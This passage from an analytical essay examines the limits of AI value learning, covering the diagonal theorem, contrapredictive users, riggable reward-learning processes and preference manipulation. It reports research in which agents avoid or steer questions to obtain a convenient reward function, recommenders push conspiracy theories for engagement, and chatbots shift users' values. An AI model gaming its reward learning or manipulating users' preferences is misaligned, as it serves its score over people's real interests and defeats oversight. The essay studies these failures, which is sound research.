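The limits are also less certain if "values" means what people would want after unlimited reflection. Someone with endless time and paper might revise a judgment many times before settling on a final one. That final judgment is limit computable but may not be computable, and no computable agent strictly learns an uncomputable reward function. On this reading, value learning could fail for a reason the diagonal theorem doesn't cover.

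A person who makes fifty choices a day for sixty years makes about 1.1 million in total. Any agent predicting those choices can make only finitely many mistakes, so what matters is how many. If a designer can narrow the possible reward functions down to 10^100, including the correct one, an agent that follows the majority vote of the remaining candidates makes at most 332 mistakes. For any deterministic agent, there is still some table of 1.1 million rewards that would make it wrong every time, but this is a problem for an assistant only if someone's wishes could match that table.

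A person's wishes are very unlikely to contradict an agent every time unless something connects them to the agent. People's values come from evolution, upbringing and culture, none of which ran the agent's program. A reward function that always contradicts a capable agent needs a program that is long, slow or both, and a thousand coin tosses would have about a 1 in 10^301 chance of producing its first thousand entries. This argument is weaker for simple agents. For example, somebody who likes to alternate between two restaurants can defeat the majority agent on every visit.

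### What a guarantee has to name

The theorem still limits what anyone can promise about a value learner. The reward functions that a total agent strictly learns all lie inside one uniformly computable list, so every such agent has built-in assumptions, whether or not its designer has written them down. A promise that a system will learn whatever people turn out to value is therefore false if taken literally. To give a sound guarantee, designers have to specify which reward functions it covers, and they can't yet do that for large neural networks.

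Promising good behaviour only "in all situations that matter" may not narrow the guarantee much, because attacks are among those situations. Anyone with a copy of the system can run it, see which answer it would give and set up a task where the other answer is right. An attacker who does this is carrying out the diagonal construction, and the resulting task is one of the situations that matter. Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying one particular system, but the designer still has to specify the situations in which it should behave well. Limiting the attacker's computing time or the kinds of task would exclude the worst case, as long as the limits hold where people use the system.

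The best reply is that most designers promise much less than an agent that can learn every computable reward function. The theorem shows that a failure exists but not that it is likely, and most uses of an assistant tolerate some failures. An assistant that books the wrong restaurant once a month is still useful. If a designer has a reasonable idea of what people tend to want, an agent that does well with high probability may be enough.

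This reply is convincing for restaurants but not for irreversible decisions. Even strict learning permits any finite number of mistakes, and one may cause a disaster. A designer worried about such decisions can't rely on the agent's long-run success and needs a separate reason to expect the agent to be right at the critical moment.

### A person who wants whatever the assistant does not recommend

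Some human wishes do depend on the assistant's program. Suppose Dana drinks either tea or coffee and always wants the one her assistant doesn't recommend.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls such a person "contrapredictive". By his definition, if coffee is worth 8 to Dana and tea is worth 5, she is contrapredictive when the pleasure of proving the prediction wrong is worth more than 3, the difference between the two drinks. If that pleasure is worth 4, she'll defy her assistant about drinks, but she won't refuse a medicine worth 100. So even a very contrary person usually stops being contrary when enough is at stake.

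Whether the assistant can satisfy Dana depends on how it serves her and on whether she reacts to what it says or can work out its private estimate and wants the opposite.

| What the assistant does | Dana contradicts what it says | Dana contradicts its private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a drink and serves it | always wrong | always wrong |
| Recommends one drink and serves the other | always right | always wrong |
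| Serves a drink chosen by a coin toss, without a recommendation | right half the time | right half the time |
| Offers both drinks and lets Dana choose | always right | always right |

If Dana reacts only to what the assistant says, her preferences are easy to learn. There are four combinations of recommended and served drinks, and she likes the two in which the drinks differ. An agent that tries all four soon learns this. The diagonal argument doesn't apply, because the recommendation is no longer the assistant's estimate of what she wants. But recommending a drink the assistant doesn't think she wants is slightly dishonest, and it may stop working once she notices and starts to contradict the assistant's private estimate instead.

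Keeping the estimate secret doesn't help if Dana can calculate it. Scriven proves that if a person who is set on defying predictions knows the predictor's information and has time to work out what follows from it, that information implies either a wrong prediction or no prediction at all. He concludes that human behaviour is in this sense essentially unpredictable.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, object that the proof needs a hidden premise. The predictor has to simulate the person and the person has to simulate the predictor, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumes that both can finish. Without this assumption, his argument shows only that for every predictor there is some possible person it can't predict, not that there is one person whom no predictor can predict. The diagonal theorem has the same form: for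 every computable agent, there is some computable reward function it can't learn. Scriven points out that someone with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions, so if Dana is choosing between two drinks and two assistants disagree about which she will pick, one of them is right.

Dana couldn't do a modern assistant's calculations in her head, but she could run a second copy of the assistant on the same record of her past choices. The essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses a puzzle about a rebel and a prediction machine. It compares the puzzle to the halting problem and notes that the rebel and the machine could be the same person.

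The assistant could also announce a probability instead of a drink. If it says that Dana will take tea with probability p, and she then takes tea with probability 1 − p, it can be right by announcing 50%. But if she behaves like the weather in Dawid's example, always taking tea when p is below 50% and never otherwise, no probability it announces is right.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence them. The paper uses a statistical standard of accuracy that a series of forecasts can meet even if no single forecast is exact, as with calibrated weather forecasts, so the result doesn't contradict the example. Accuracy of this kind may not help to decide which drink to make.

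Letting Dana choose works in both columns of the table because the assistant no longer needs a correct estimate. But the assistant has to offer every option. If the kitchen has three drinks and the assistant offers two, a person who always wants the one left out will be disappointed every time. The person also has to be able to choose. Nobody can approve each step of a program that makes a thousand decisions a second, and patients often ask for a recommendation because they can't judge the treatments themselves.

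### Learning processes that an agent can steer

Dana's wishes depend on the assistant, but the assistant gains nothing from this. In other cases an agent can act so that it learns a more convenient reward function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already trying to maximise it. In its running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor gives 1, so a child who wants a high score has a reason to ask whichever parent will say "banker".

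Armstrong and colleagues test this in a small grid world. The agent starts between a pile of money and a stethoscope, with the father one square away and the mother two. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward function is half the banker's and half the doctor's.

In one version both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knows this. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would score 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The agent instead avoids asking and goes straight to the money, which is worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under its undecided reward function but −0.1 under the correct one, the doctor's.

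The agent can also ask a question when it already knows the answer. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it walks to the mother before it collects the money, because only her answer makes the money count in full. It scores 9.5, although going directly to the money would have scored 9.9, and the detour wastes time under both the banker reward and the doctor reward.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it will learn. They prove that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy is sometimes certain to do worse than another policy under every reward function it might learn.

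Keeping the average fixed doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. White winning and black winning are still equally likely to be its goal, so the process is not riggable. The agent still makes the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

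A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but can't change. Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by referring to what would have happened without the agent. For example, they could tell the agent to maximise the reward function somebody would have put in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own reward function in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about which one would otherwise have been there.

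The drawback is that people have to decide a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. In the grid world, the designers also had to decide beforehand that the mother's answer was the correct one.

This failure is harder to notice than the diagonal one. An agent that acts on its estimates earns 0 on its diagonal reward function, so something is clearly wrong. The agent that avoids the question records a score of 4.9, which gives it no reason to ask.

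### Preferences that change under influence

The parents in the grid world keep the same opinions whatever the agent does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers people whose opinions the agent can change. The reward function is written R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, and the agent's actions can change θ.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so he rates the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. The sum of the ratings is positive from the third conspiracy theory onwards, so a system that maximises this sum does best to keep showing them if it has time to show at least three. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement have roughly this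 objective.

They also prove that if a person has two possible states of mind and a change from the first to the second is permanent, a system that looks far enough ahead will always make the change when the changed person can give a higher average reward, by some fixed margin, than the original ever could. Looking less far ahead removes some incentives to change people and adds others. Clickbait, for example, gains attention immediately and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that ignores the future has the strongest incentive to use it.

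Using only the person's original preferences also causes problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him believing in them, and to persuade him again if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards questionable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The most careful objective allows only policies that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as doing nothing, and in Bob's case the only such policy is to do nothing.

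Recent experiments show that chatbots change what people say they value. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 participants to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. High ratings fell on average from about 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Conversations about other subjects did not change the ratings, and participants found both chatbots equally convincing.

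The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings also tend to drift when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation.

A chatbot can also change people's priorities without being told to. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults give advice on other people's dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or argue for any values. They then gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than participants who had read a fixed AI-written text. The difference was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, and it had almost disappeared by the next task. The lasting effect that Teng and colleagues found may therefore require deliberate persuasion,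 though the two experiments measured different things.

Preferences about AI may be especially easy to change, because every conversation with an AI also gives people experience of using one. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants to choose between discussing an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned them a partner at random. After five minutes with an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect also appeared among people who had asked for a human.

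In a 28-day trial with 981 people, the share who would discuss personal matters with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would discuss them with a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Both shares barely changed among people the researchers told to discuss impersonal topics with the AI, so the personal conversations apparently caused the shift.

These figures don't show that anyone was manipulated. Participants also reported that the AI was more supportive than they had expected, so some may have just corrected a mistaken belief. Bob's example has the same ambiguity. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable.

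People's ratings may also not match their behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how strongly a language model tried to befriend its users. At first, users found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. After four weeks of conversations, the difference had fallen to 4 points, but users of the friendly versions felt sadder when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings, which developers commonly use for training, overstate how much people approve of such behaviour in the long run. A value learner would infer different values for these users depending on whether it relied on their first ratings, their later ratings or their wish to continue.

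### How influence can make a wrong estimate come true

People in these experiments, unlike a diagonal reward function, mostly moved towards what the system argued for or offered. This influence can make an agent look successful even if it has learned nothing.

Suppose an assistant always estimates that its user wants a podcast, although at first she would rather have music 70% of the time. Each podcast recommendation reduces her chance of wanting music by a tenth of its current value. After 20 recommendations, the next estimate has about an 8.5% chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong estimates over all time is 0.7 + 0.63 + 0.567 + … = 7, so with probability one, the errors eventually stop.

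This assistant has learned what its user wants under the definition of strict learning, even though it ignored everything she did. An assistant that always recommended music would have been wrong less often from the start. Measured against the user's original preferences, this assistant is wrong 70% of the time forever. The definition works in the basic setting only because the agent can't affect the reward function there.

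More feedback doesn't reveal the mistake, because the feedback increasingly confirms the estimate. The same could happen with the preferences that Shi and colleagues studied. An assistant might wrongly conclude that a user would rather confide in an AI than in a friend, and encourage personal conversations for that reason. After a month of these conversations, she might actually prefer the AI. To detect the original mistake, someone would have to record the user's preferences beforehand or compare her with similar people who never used the assistant.

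In other environments that respond to the agent's policy, such as Death in Damascus, the agent at least receives low rewards when its estimates fail. But an assistant may receive higher rewards for changing its user's preferences than for serving her original ones, so training can favour changing them.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Even people whose preferences never change have to communicate them. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this may take. There are N agents, some of them human, and M objectives. Each agent has its own expectation of how well an objective is met, and for every objective the expectations of any two agents must end up within ε of each other, with high probability. In the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of

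M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. With 10 objectives, 100 agents and an ε of 0.001, this is about a million bits, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the figure, while doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

A halting oracle would remove the limit set by the diagonal theorem, but not this one. An agent with such an oracle strictly learns every computable reward function, but it would still have to exchange as many bits as any other agent, because Nayebi's bound already assumes unlimited computing power. Having fewer objectives would reduce the number of bits required. The diagonal theorem does not rule out learning when the set of candidate reward functions is finite.

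A million bits is also very little, less than a short voice message contains. The bound becomes a practical obstacle only if the number of objectives or agents is enormous, for example if each of exponentially many possible situations has its own objective. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating on the situations where safety matters most. The recommendation is sensible, but the conclusion depends on how one counts values, because M may be small if a few principles settle most cases.

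Nayebi also gives an algorithm that always reaches agreement, so the task is possible for any finite number of objectives. However, the maximum number of messages it is guaranteed to need is far above the lower bound. In the example with 100 agents, if agreement may fail 1% of the time, that maximum is around 10^27 messages, not counting the part that depends on the number of possible situations. The number of messages actually needed could lie anywhere between the two bounds.

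The figures are far larger for agents with limited computing power. Nayebi calculates that two such agents with a single objective and very loose standards might need about 10^(10^13) steps. This is an upper limit for one method, which makes the agents imitate ideal reasoners, so a different method might need far fewer.

A separate result shows why rare dangers are hard to find. If two agents' beliefs differ only about something with a probability of one in a million, they need about a million random samples to find the difference. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people intended, is inevitable in large environments. But the proof covers agents that sample at random, so testers who know where to look for a danger can find it sooner.

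Nayebi's standard for success is agreement, which doesn't guarantee that the agents agree on what people originally wanted. A system that gradually persuaded everybody to share its mistaken estimates would also meet that standard.
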